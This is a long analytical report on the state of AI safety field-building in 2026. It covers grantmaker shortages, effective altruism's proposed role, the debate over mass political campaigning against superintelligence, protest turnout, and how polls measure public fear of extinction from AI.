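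Much of the new money will pay for jobs. The foundation has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and its grantmakers recommended $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving now says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". A recruiting post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. Recruiting posts usually stress the importance of the job, but the foundation has little reason to invent a difficulty in spending its own money.

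More donors may follow. A commenter on Bergal's essay expected large donations from people who had become rich through Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours thought donations might surge if the company went public. It did so in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported. Nobody yet knows how much of the resulting wealth will reach the field or how soon. If money grows faster than the supply of capable people, each additional one becomes more valuable, and so does an organisation that can produce them.

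This is probably the best argument for the field-builders' view, though it supports some of their work much more than the rest. A foundation can approve a grant in days but cannot produce an experienced research manager that quickly. Coefficient Giving particularly wants to hire people who can set strategy and build new programmes. A course that helps a hospital administrator or a senior engineer move into the field may therefore do more to relieve the shortage than a course for undergraduates, even if undergraduates are more numerous and easier to persuade.

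### When recruiting does harm

The value of a change can also be negative, in which case the multiplier increases the harm. A recruiter may draw someone away from a better job or into a harmful one. Bergal adds that field-builders can misrepresent the ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give influence to someone who makes the field worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried among the substantial negatives in the history of work on catastrophic risk, but thinks the work has done more good than harm.

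80,000 Hours considers bad outcomes much rarer than good ones. Its staff say most outreach prompts people to think harder about their careers, and that people tend to notice when advice does not suit them. They also doubt that many people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but acknowledge that people who never got involved are hard to survey. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a survey of the field will not include a student who found the local group off-putting and went into banking.

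Recruits may also be giving up worthwhile work. One commenter on Bergal's essay had met dozens of people with experience in areas such as public health who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills and interests. Another replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both could be right, since two good career changes do not show that the average one is good. The gain from each change is only the good the person does in AI safety beyond what they would have done in public health.

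Several commenters worried most about training people who then help to make AI more powerful. One commenter defended MATS with a hypothetical example. If 10,000 researchers work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safer, a programme that sends 500 people to each side improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A commenter who appeared to work at MATS said the real split is much better, with alumni holding about eight safety jobs for every one on capabilities.

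The ratio is reassuring only if the balance between the two groups matters most. If the time left to prepare matters more, adding 500 capabilities researchers could do harm even if the ratio improves. The distinction between the groups is also unclear. Another commenter feared that research to make today's systems more reliable could speed up AI development without solving the harder problem of controlling systems far more capable than people. Bergal replies that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that field-builders can do little to speed it up further.

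One critic in the same discussion thinks programmes are likely to be harmful if they lead mostly to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and likely to be good if they put people in a position to help others understand the situation. Bergal also wants sceptics to judge programmes individually, because someone who thinks much of the field has done harm may still find a particular course or workshop worth supporting.

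## The view that effective altruism is still needed for unsettled questions

Training more people helps only if somebody knows what they should do. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours thinks nobody knows this yet for much of the work on AI. She compares the effort to a start-up still testing its products, rather than a factory that could double its output by doubling its staff. If she is right, the field needs people who can work out for themselves what to do, and she thinks effective altruism is still the best place to find them.

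### Koehler's argument

Koehler first argues that it is hard to tell which work on AI does good, because people are trying to improve a future they don't understand. They have to keep reconsidering their plans, and faster if AI progress accelerates. One objection is that research agendas have begun to take shape. Koehler accepts this in some areas, such as the governance of AI chips, but says the danger of people using AI to seize power has surfaced only recently, and researchers are still trying to define the problem.

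Koehler also expects AI to raise moral questions that common sense cannot settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to build them. She thinks people can behave well in familiar situations without talking about morality, because past experience and reasoning have already shaped their instincts. In a new situation, she thinks, they have to reason about what is right and then act on their conclusion.

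Her last premise is that AI is full of money, hype and politics, and that a moral community can help its members resist these temptations by admiring people who do the right thing over those who do the fashionable or profitable thing. A commenter on her memo added that it is getting harder to judge people's motives from the fact that they work on AI.

She concludes that effective altruism at least partly meets these needs. Its stated goal is to do good effectively, not to solve any particular problem, so its members can always reopen the question of what to work on. They have also come up with new moral ideas, such as earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary.

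Koehler compares EA with three alternatives. She considers the rationalists flexible, inventive and focused on AI, but more interested in reasoning well than in doing good. The professional AI safety community is good at concrete work partly because its members don't constantly reconsider their aims, but this also makes it a poor place to question those aims. She also finds it focused on American and human interests, and therefore uneasy about AI rights that might conflict with human welfare. The School for Moral Ambition, launched by the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman, is explicitly moral and perhaps flexible, but does not seem to work on AI.

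Koehler admits that she doesn't know these communities well, and because her job includes promoting EA, she might be expected to rank it first. She also says it is reasonable to try to make the AI safety community more flexible and morally serious. If that succeeded, her argument would no longer support a separate movement. Her case against starting a new movement is stronger, because doing so would take time and probably fail.

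### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025 Will MacAskill proposed a programme based on a similar argument. He suggested that EA keep its existing causes and also take on the transition to a society with artificial general intelligence. Some people instead expected the movement to fade away, and others wanted it to return to global poverty and animal welfare. The new work would include AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed, and what people would then owe them), AI character (how companies design their systems to behave), and the danger that a few people could use AI to take power. He suggested that these and other neglected topics make up 30% or more of what EA courses teach, and that about 15% of members work mainly on them, rising to 30% or more.

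MacAskill thinks a recruit to one of these areas is generally worth more than another recruit to technical safety, mainly because so few people work in them. Technical safety has MATS, other fellowships and very high salaries, while many of the other areas offer almost no way to enter the field. He also argues that a student who is 20 now and needs three years of training would start contributing to technical safety in 2028 at the earliest, perhaps too late to affect whether the first very powerful systems are safe. Questions about power and rights will remain open after that.

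The weakness is that these areas have few jobs. MacAskill expects most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch when the field is ready. That advice is awkward given that he thinks there may be so little time.

He also thinks improving the movement's culture now matters more than enlarging it, and illustrates the point with a formula borrowed from economics:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

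In the formula, V is the good the movement does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is the quality of its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters relative to labour. A 10% improvement in A always raises V by 10%, so the same improvement does more good as money and labour grow, and MacAskill expects both to grow quickly. Nobody can measure A, so the formula illustrates his opinion but isn't evidence for it.

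In February 2026 MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some safety researchers had objected to a draft because it understated EA's value to their field. They said colleagues who thought about the whole problem of controlling superintelligence contributed much more than those who treated safety as just a job.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, doubted that anyone could solve some of these problems without pausing AI development for decades. AI welfare, for instance, may depend on understanding consciousness. He feared the proposal would create a group whose livelihoods and status depended on believing in their own solutions, which would make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill, who also favours slowing down, replied that partial progress counts and that extra time brings diminishing returns. If the value of time grows logarithmically, stretching the critical period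 from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. Dai answered that a good future may depend on solving several problems at once, in which case a short delay could achieve much less.

### Losing the wider purpose

*The Soul of EA is in Trouble* discusses what happens to people who keep working on AI but drop the ethics that led them to it. It gives an account, labelled as fictionalised, of a retreat where three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian, when the author would once have expected about 70%. A talk on earning to give, formerly a staple of the movement, drew polite nods and some mild offence.

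The author's main fear is that an organisation will lose sight of its purpose while building influence. It may work on respectable, lower-stakes problems first, intending to use the influence it gains against existential risk later. By then its staff may have forgotten why they wanted it, like a politician who has spent a whole career compromising. A commenter described three ways this could happen: leaders keep postponing using their influence, new hires gradually change the organisation's values, or staff begin to seek status among outsiders who don't care about extinction.

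As a safeguard, the author wants people in AI safety to look regularly at something as concrete as factory farming and explain why their own project matters more. That seems a good habit even for someone who always reaches the same answer. But the author is warning about where the trend may lead, and concedes that most of the compromises so far look sensible.

A commenter on Reardon's essay about reviving EA groups thought the damage was further along. They argued that if the movement has settled on AI, people in other fields gain less from its conferences and stop coming, even though they are best placed to notice if it has made a mistake. Another commenter pointed out that funding for other causes was growing, with Coefficient Giving adding $175 million to the $100 million it had already planned to give through the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2026. The first commenter conceded that they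 had overstated the shortage of money, but said they still found far fewer grants and fellowships for individuals than five years earlier. Koehler's case depends on the movement's willingness to change its mind, so losing dissenters would weaken that case even if total funding kept rising.

### Does the movement change people or select them?

One reader of Koehler's memo thought that EA outreach worked mainly by attracting people who already liked this kind of reasoning and connecting them, and that teaching the concepts achieved little unless the student was already a "proto-EA". Another replied that outreach often strengthened that inclination or spread the ideas more widely.

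MacAskill quotes a list of influential people in AI who are at least close to EA, including Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger. The list shows that the movement has able people around it, but not that it made them able. EA can hardly have taught Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is also on the list, to take AI seriously, because he founded his institute 11 years before anyone coined the name "effective altruism". eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) gives a better example of persuasion, quoting a geneticist at the movement's New York conference who had found EA's focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" and later decided he had been wrong.

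Selecting people could still be useful if they would not otherwise meet. But in that case a good forum might work as well as a course in moral philosophy, and MacAskill himself rates LessWrong above the EA Forum for serious discussion.

Selection also has a drawback. A researcher who studies how humanity might gradually lose control to AI worried about the kind of people EA would send. Many effective altruists are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and this researcher thought they tended to frame problems in terms of individuals and overlook how power can shift from people to larger structures. The researcher would probably decline an offer of twice as many colleagues if they all leaned that way. This is a serious objection to making one movement the main source of people to work on open moral questions, even if each recruit is thoughtful.

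There are examples for and against the claim that a moral community resists the influence of money. MacAskill cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up much of his family's wealth to be free to speak about AI. But Sam Bankman-Fried professed the movement's ideals and committed fraud. Another of MacAskill's readers complained that members cannot punish bad behaviour, even with a symbolic vote. The community's admiration alone may not restrain a member who can get admiration elsewhere.

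Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the harsher charge that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), says global health has for many years received much more of the money than AI. That counts against the claim that the whole movement is self-serving, but the share going to other effective altruists could still be growing.

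### A broad agenda and a clear message

People can warn the public about extinction in a sentence, but a movement that also asks about animals, distant poverty and the rights of machines is harder to explain and easier to mock. eNCA quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign that the memo was part of.

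In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), a former diplomat who has followed the movement since 2017 complains that the public now associates it with the claim that AI will kill everyone, a view many members don't hold, even in AI safety. Such a prominent warning draws attention away from open questions, and the people asking them are then held responsible for it.

MacAskill's agenda would probably make this worse. Voters may find it odd to hear from the same people that AI could kill them and that it may deserve legal protection. Both claims could be true, and a philosopher can hold both without much trouble, but a campaigner can't reconcile them in two minutes with a legislator. The simplest solution is for different organisations to argue for each claim, though opponents have little reason to respect the distinction.

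### What the movement did in 2026

CEA had deliberately put growth aside in 2024, according to CEA's *Stewardship*, its strategy for the next two years. It then made growth its main aim. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, give these figures for its programmes:

| People | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 |
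| Starting to make substantial changes | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Recent participants in "high-impact" jobs | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |
| Attending EA Global conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 |

The first group has about 40,000 people, far more than the active movement, because anyone who viewed three pages of its website qualified. The groups overlap, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. Li and colleagues do not claim that CEA caused the career changes.

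Other figures suggest that the movement is small but recovering. The London conference in 2025 drew 1,596 people, 12% more than the year before and the most at any EA Global, its organiser reported in *A reflection on EA Global London*. By early 2026 more than 10,000 people had pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, an EA charity. Peter Singer, whose philosophy helped inspire the movement, says there are tens of thousands of effective altruists worldwide (Singer, 2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). In November 2026 Robinson told the news agency AFP that EA was "on an up", citing attendance in New York the month before.

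The movement has been slower to take up MacAskill's ideas. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026), by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, sets a target of 10–15% growth for the year but does not mention his proposal. It also recalls CEA's decision, announced in August 2024, to recommit to a "principles-first" EA. MacAskill supports that approach, but he warned in his 2025 essay that the phrase could become an excuse to keep the same old causes. When someone on the EA Forum called for a course based on his essay, a volunteer drafted a reading list and asked for suggestions in the comments on *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do*.

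CEA also cut staffing for the forum, where MacAskill had hoped to revive debate, from about five full-time equivalents to two in 2025 and slightly over one and a half in 2026. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (Sarah, 2026), the forum's departing head was proud of meeting the growth targets but not convinced that the movement was still good at working out how to do the most good. She expects CEA's strategy to start addressing that in 2027.

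## The view that the task is now a mass political movement, and the case against

Effective altruists want more people who can reason carefully about AI. Campaigners think the field's demand that companies stop racing to build superintelligence is already clear enough, but that too few voters support it. When PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, told the organisers she agreed with them but needed more public support. PauseAI's leaders think many politicians are in her position. A good briefing may convince these politicians, but to act they would have to fight a rich industry over something their voters never mention.

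### The case for a coalition

AI safety researchers long preferred private influence to public campaigning, partly because they feared that talk of immensely powerful machines would encourage people to build them. Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing half of Humans First, told Transformer that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence, and that the field needs allies with power of their own. He says that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the groups that organise will shape the law.

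McCoy would start with the people AI already harms, because he thinks they will fight hardest. He calls worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which is that a few investors and executives are gaining enormous power and nobody can restrain them. If he is right, a worker angry about layoffs and a researcher afraid of extinction have the same opponent, and neither has to pretend to share the other's motive.

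John Sherman, a former television producer in Baltimore, runs GuardRail Now, a non-profit that warns the public about extinction from AI. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks campaigners have to reach the subject by "side roads". The article illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about his employer's new AI policies and about a data centre going up behind the local school. He doesn't know what his teenager does on ChatGPT, and his older child talks of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants campaigners to approach families like this through the worries they already have. He also wants to make unsafe AI "bad for business", since the companies depend on customers, workers and investors as well as on politicians.

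PauseAI is warier of taking up other issues. Its leaders want a movement with one demand, an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI, and they have tried to design an organisation that will keep to it. National chapters adopt a common charter, and the central body can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI does use fear of unemployment to introduce people to its cause, in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", but it avoids associating itself with general hostility to AI.

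### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published the fullest case against building a mass movement, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, in September 2025. Leicht argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and judge its success by progress on those demands, so changing one can feel like betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology does. Leicht says a movement founded on the demand for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be unworkable today.

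Supporters would also struggle to see whether they were making progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths each year, but nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards more tangible and popular causes, such as the environment or opposition to big technology companies.

This would affect which laws politicians pass. A precise demand from voters gives legislators a reason to meet it. If legislators hear only that people want AI regulation, they can choose whatever is easiest to pass and claim the credit, even if it does nothing about the most serious dangers.

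Leicht also thinks the field could lose support it already has. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes the opposition worked because it looked genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous months organising it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing, passing off a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous one.

The field's other asset is its experts' credibility, and Leicht fears that opponents would hold those experts responsible for the movement's worst moments. Research on other causes suggests that radical activists can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly separate. That may be difficult in AI safety, where groups often share funders. The movement does have radicals. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes a hunger strike aimed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, neither of which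 responded. One activist, Guido Reichstadter, lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days.

He would prefer a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against sexual images of children. Unions could similarly represent workers, and artists could campaign on copyright. Such groups would have less to lose from a change in AI safety policy, because they would never have promised their members that they would prevent extinction.

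One reader replied that populist movements can survive a change of demands, as the coalition behind Brexit did when it regrouped around migration and control. But the example supports Leicht's argument almost as much as it weakens it, because the coalition survived by following its supporters' grievances. A movement against extinction that did the same could end up campaigning for something else.

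McCoy calls Leicht's attitude "anti-politics" and warns that a field which refuses to organise will find its concerns left out of the law. Transformer adds that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so the issue may need a coalition to get any attention. But that low ranking is also a reason to fear a coalition, because when allies have to give something up in a negotiation, the easiest demand to drop is the one that matters least to most of them.

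### What coalitions have done to the original aim

Humans First is the closest thing to a test of the argument. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the centre lent it start-up money. It launched in March as a non-partisan group with left and right coalitions. In April it became purely conservative under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The left coalition began to form a separate organisation, and McCoy has since departed.

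By the summer, Humans First was coordinating protests against data centres. At one in New Jersey, Transformer found more than 30 people, hardly any of whom knew much about the group beyond its name. They had come to stop a local data centre. Even if they succeed, the company can build somewhere else, and the risk of extinction will be much the same.

Humans First also faced accusations of astroturfing. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, said the organisation "poses as conservative" and uses a left-wing network to set up its protests. Critics also pointed to the Center for AI Safety's funding from Coefficient Giving. Kremer replied that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. Transformer found this criticism mostly on social media and in private conversations in Washington, but thought it played a significant part in the April rebrand.

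Two of Leicht's predictions came true within months. However, the New Jersey residents were already fighting their data centre before Humans First joined them, and Kremer still makes the broader case for AI safety to members of Congress. The group also split over party loyalty, a problem that Leicht had not emphasised and that a coalition around any other cause might have faced.

Irreplaceable, the group behind October's national walkout, has so far kept extinction on its agenda, although its founders came from other causes. It demands "a say" in how people use AI, "a stake" in the economy, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that pose existential risks. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners as varied as National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. It quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within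 a decade above 10%, and then discusses jobs, climate and surveillance.

Agreeing on a bill will be a harder test for those partners. In Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, the organisers intend to negotiate a shared federal agenda in 2027, press candidates on it in 2028, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This timetable is sensible for American politics but slow for anyone who expects superintelligence before then. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher almost two years before that date.

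The Future of Life Institute has tried both a narrow demand and a broad one. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Five months later the institute helped to coordinate a declaration by Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles under five themes. One theme is keeping humans in charge, so the declaration still covers the original concern, but a politician could honour most of the principles without doing anything about superintelligence.

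Workers may also be less reliable allies than McCoy hopes. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that many American unions see reasons to back the industry, despite predictions of large job losses. Others oppose it, including the nurses' union in the walkout, so a coalition cannot recruit "labour" as a single group.

### How many people turn up

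| Date in 2026 | Protest | Main demand or complaint | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others, London | A pause, alongside many present harms | About 300 at its peak |
| March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A pause if every company agrees | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Opposition to AI | About two dozen |
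| 20 October | Irreplaceable, 50 American cities and campuses | A freeze on AI development | About two dozen outside OpenAI |
| 21 November | PauseAI, London | A pause on advanced AI | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| 5 December | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Control of AI companies and data centres | Hundreds |

The February march brought together people who disagreed about what was wrong with AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators who feared for their work, many people worried about water and data centres, and a computing graduate who feared extinction. Pull the Plug, a British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, said 500 people attended over the whole day. In San Francisco the next month, the crowd was mostly male and nearly all white, and many of the placards would have been hard for a passer-by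 to understand.

American turnout did not obviously improve later in the year. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters outside a large technology conference in September. October's walkout reached many more places, but the reported crowds were small. At one New York college, dozens of students took part, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

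McCoy told Transformer in the spring that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but it apparently did in London in November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives PauseAI's turnout as around 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı reported hundreds. Chris, a 33-year-old marcher, admitted to the agency that his fear of superintelligence sounded crazy and like science fiction.

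Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion marched from the same BBC building to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction. Hundreds came, so the broader appeal drew no more people than the narrow one, and perhaps fewer. The counts are rough, and PauseAI had gained many new supporters in September, so the comparison cannot show that extinction is the better message. It does show that a campaign about extinction can draw a crowd without adding other grievances.

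One objection is that the protests may grow too slowly. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that rate would give about 700 in November, which is close to the actual turnout. A commenter noted that some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human experts by February 2029. At the same rate, a march would draw only about 10,600 people by then, and would not reach a million until around the end of 2032. PauseAI's leaders reply that a sudden event can multiply a movement's size overnight if it already has enough organisers to absorb newcomers.

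### Talking about extinction directly

Some organisations have taken their warnings about extinction directly to the public without joining a broad coalition. ControlAI, which won the support of more than a hundred British lawmakers by talking about extinction, also pays popular video makers to explain the danger. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Akshyae Singh's eight-week Frame Fellowship trains creators to make this kind of material themselves.

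The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed its approach the most. For decades its leaders regarded persuading the public as a distraction, but in September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley office the following February, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest in March. That September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Nobody can tell how much the meeting contributed, but the bill suggests that a politician known for attacking billionaires can take up the risk of extinction without anyone presenting it as a different issue.

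Campaigners who are open about their concern with extinction also avoid one common-sense objection. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a critic of the campaigns writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. Sherman has said openly that he uses other issues to lead people to the risk of extinction, so he is not hiding his aim. A campaigner who talked to parents only about chatbots and kept quiet about extinction would deserve the criticism.

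### The industry's money

Campaigners have little hope of outspending the AI companies. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers include venture capitalists and AI executives such as Greg Brockman of OpenAI. By spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, which is less than a hundredth of the lower figure.

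Spitfire News reports that AI companies were spending millions in a New York congressional race to stop Alex Bores, a former data scientist who wants to regulate the largest AI companies. Humans First held a town hall in the same district, and just over fifty people came. Organisers have since started a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance, which Blavity says tech workers and unions support.

The imbalance is a good argument against relying on private access to politicians, who also hear from donors. It is less clearly an argument for a mass movement, because an opponent with $75 million can tell voters about any foolish thing a protester says. This is the danger Leicht had in mind.

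### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI earlier in the year. Within two days police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

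The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anyone can post on a public server, so the messages do not make him a representative of the group.

Some people fear that warnings of extinction encourage such violence, because someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may think almost anything is justified. A year earlier, in May 2025, the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to talk to the public about AI risk. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after recordings emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down. Nothing connects him to the attack on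 Altman's house.

Transformer argues that organising makes violence less likely, because it gives angry people something lawful to do. Its main evidence is the climate movement, which spent decades warning of catastrophe without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate campaigners have told the public that everyone may die within a few years.

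The arrest is consistent with both accounts. The suspect allegedly turned to violence even after finding a peaceful organisation, but he may have been dangerous before he found it. Thousands of others have joined the same movement without hurting anyone.

The reaction to the attack is more awkward for advocates of a broad coalition. People in AI safety quickly condemned it, while many of those who celebrated it online were outsiders who seemed to resent billionaires more than they feared superintelligence. McCoy wants to recruit people with that resentment. They may be angry whether or not anyone organises them, in which case a movement with firm rules against violence could do some good. PauseAI has such rules and says it will not ally with groups it expects to encourage violence.

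## How many people fear extinction from AI

Polls of Americans between August 2025 and September 2026 put the share who fear extinction from AI anywhere from 16% to 73%. Opinion was changing during those 13 months, but much of the gap comes from differences between the questions. Even surveys taken in the same month can differ widely when they ask different questions. In April 2023, 12% of Americans in one survey named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, while 46% in another were concerned that it would end the human race.

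The strictest polls measure unprompted concern with an open question. The Existential Risk Observatory runs them in the United States, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, ran one in Britain. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had Americans choose from a list of 11 possible causes of extinction. The Argument asked voters whether extinction was likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll for the news site Politico that asked how great the risk was. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how many people are concerned. In the table, words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own and the rest is paraphrase.

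| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | December 2022 to 2026 | About 300 American adults each time | List three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | 7%, rising to 34% |
| Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | List three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years | 9% |
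| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 adult American citizens | Choose up to three causes from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 American registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% |
| Politico poll, in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | 2,064 American adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
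| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | American adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### Why the answers differ

The same view could count as fear of extinction in some of these polls and not in others. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 15% chance of wiping out humanity before 2100. That was roughly the median estimate in an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, although the most common answer was about 1%. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned, and she might tell Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate, but she would not tell The Argument that extinction was likely. If she also thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more dangerous, she would not include AI in her three answers to the Observatory or choose it from YouGov's list.

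The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Parents can be concerned about kidnapping because it would be so terrible, even though they know it is very rare. Similarly, some respondents may be reporting how bad they think extinction would be rather than how likely. Quinnipiac's wording is particularly easy to agree with, since AI only has to "potentially" threaten survival.

The reported level of concern also depends on which answers a journalist adds together. In the Politico poll, 17% chose "almost certain". Adding the 20% who chose "significant" gives 37%, and adding the 26% who thought the risk moderate gives 63%. All three figures are accurate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) used the largest, so its terrified majority includes people who saw only a moderate risk. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human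 Survival* (2026) similarly combined answers from the Quinnipiac poll, where nearly half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned.

Differences in questions and samples make it risky to compare polls from different years. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The Argument's figure three years later was 27%, but The Argument asked a different question and polled registered voters, who tend to be older than adults in general. Older Americans worry less about AI; in YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

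#### Prompting and the limit of three answers

How many people choose AI depends heavily on whether the question lists it. Rethink Priorities compared its open question with a 2023 British YouGov poll that offered a list. About 17% chose AI from the list, but only 9% named it unprompted. The pattern was reversed for climate change, which 38% chose from the list and 58% named unprompted.

The number of answers people gave may explain the result for climate change. Nearly everyone in the open survey gave all three answers, whereas people given a list chose about two causes on average. Choosing fewer causes should have lowered the figure for each one, yet the figure for AI was almost twice as high with the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. If that worry is common, the open question misses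 some people who are already afraid, like the marcher in London who admitted that his fear sounded like science fiction.

The limit of three answers also means that the results depend on how people rank AI against other dangers. Someone can come to fear AI much more and still not name it, because she fears three other things more. The share naming AI can also rise without anyone fearing it more, if people stop worrying about another danger and name AI instead. The Observatory began its surveys in December 2022, when the Covid pandemic was still a recent memory, so some of the later increase could have come from people worrying less about pandemics.

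#### How easily people agree

Survey researchers use the term "agreement bias" for people's tendency to accept whatever a question suggests. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction, and 25% said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. When YouGov let respondents choose up to three answers from a list in August 2025, 2% chose aliens. The three-answer limit explains some of the difference, but the 2023 poll also let people say they were "somewhat concerned" about aliens without giving up another answer.

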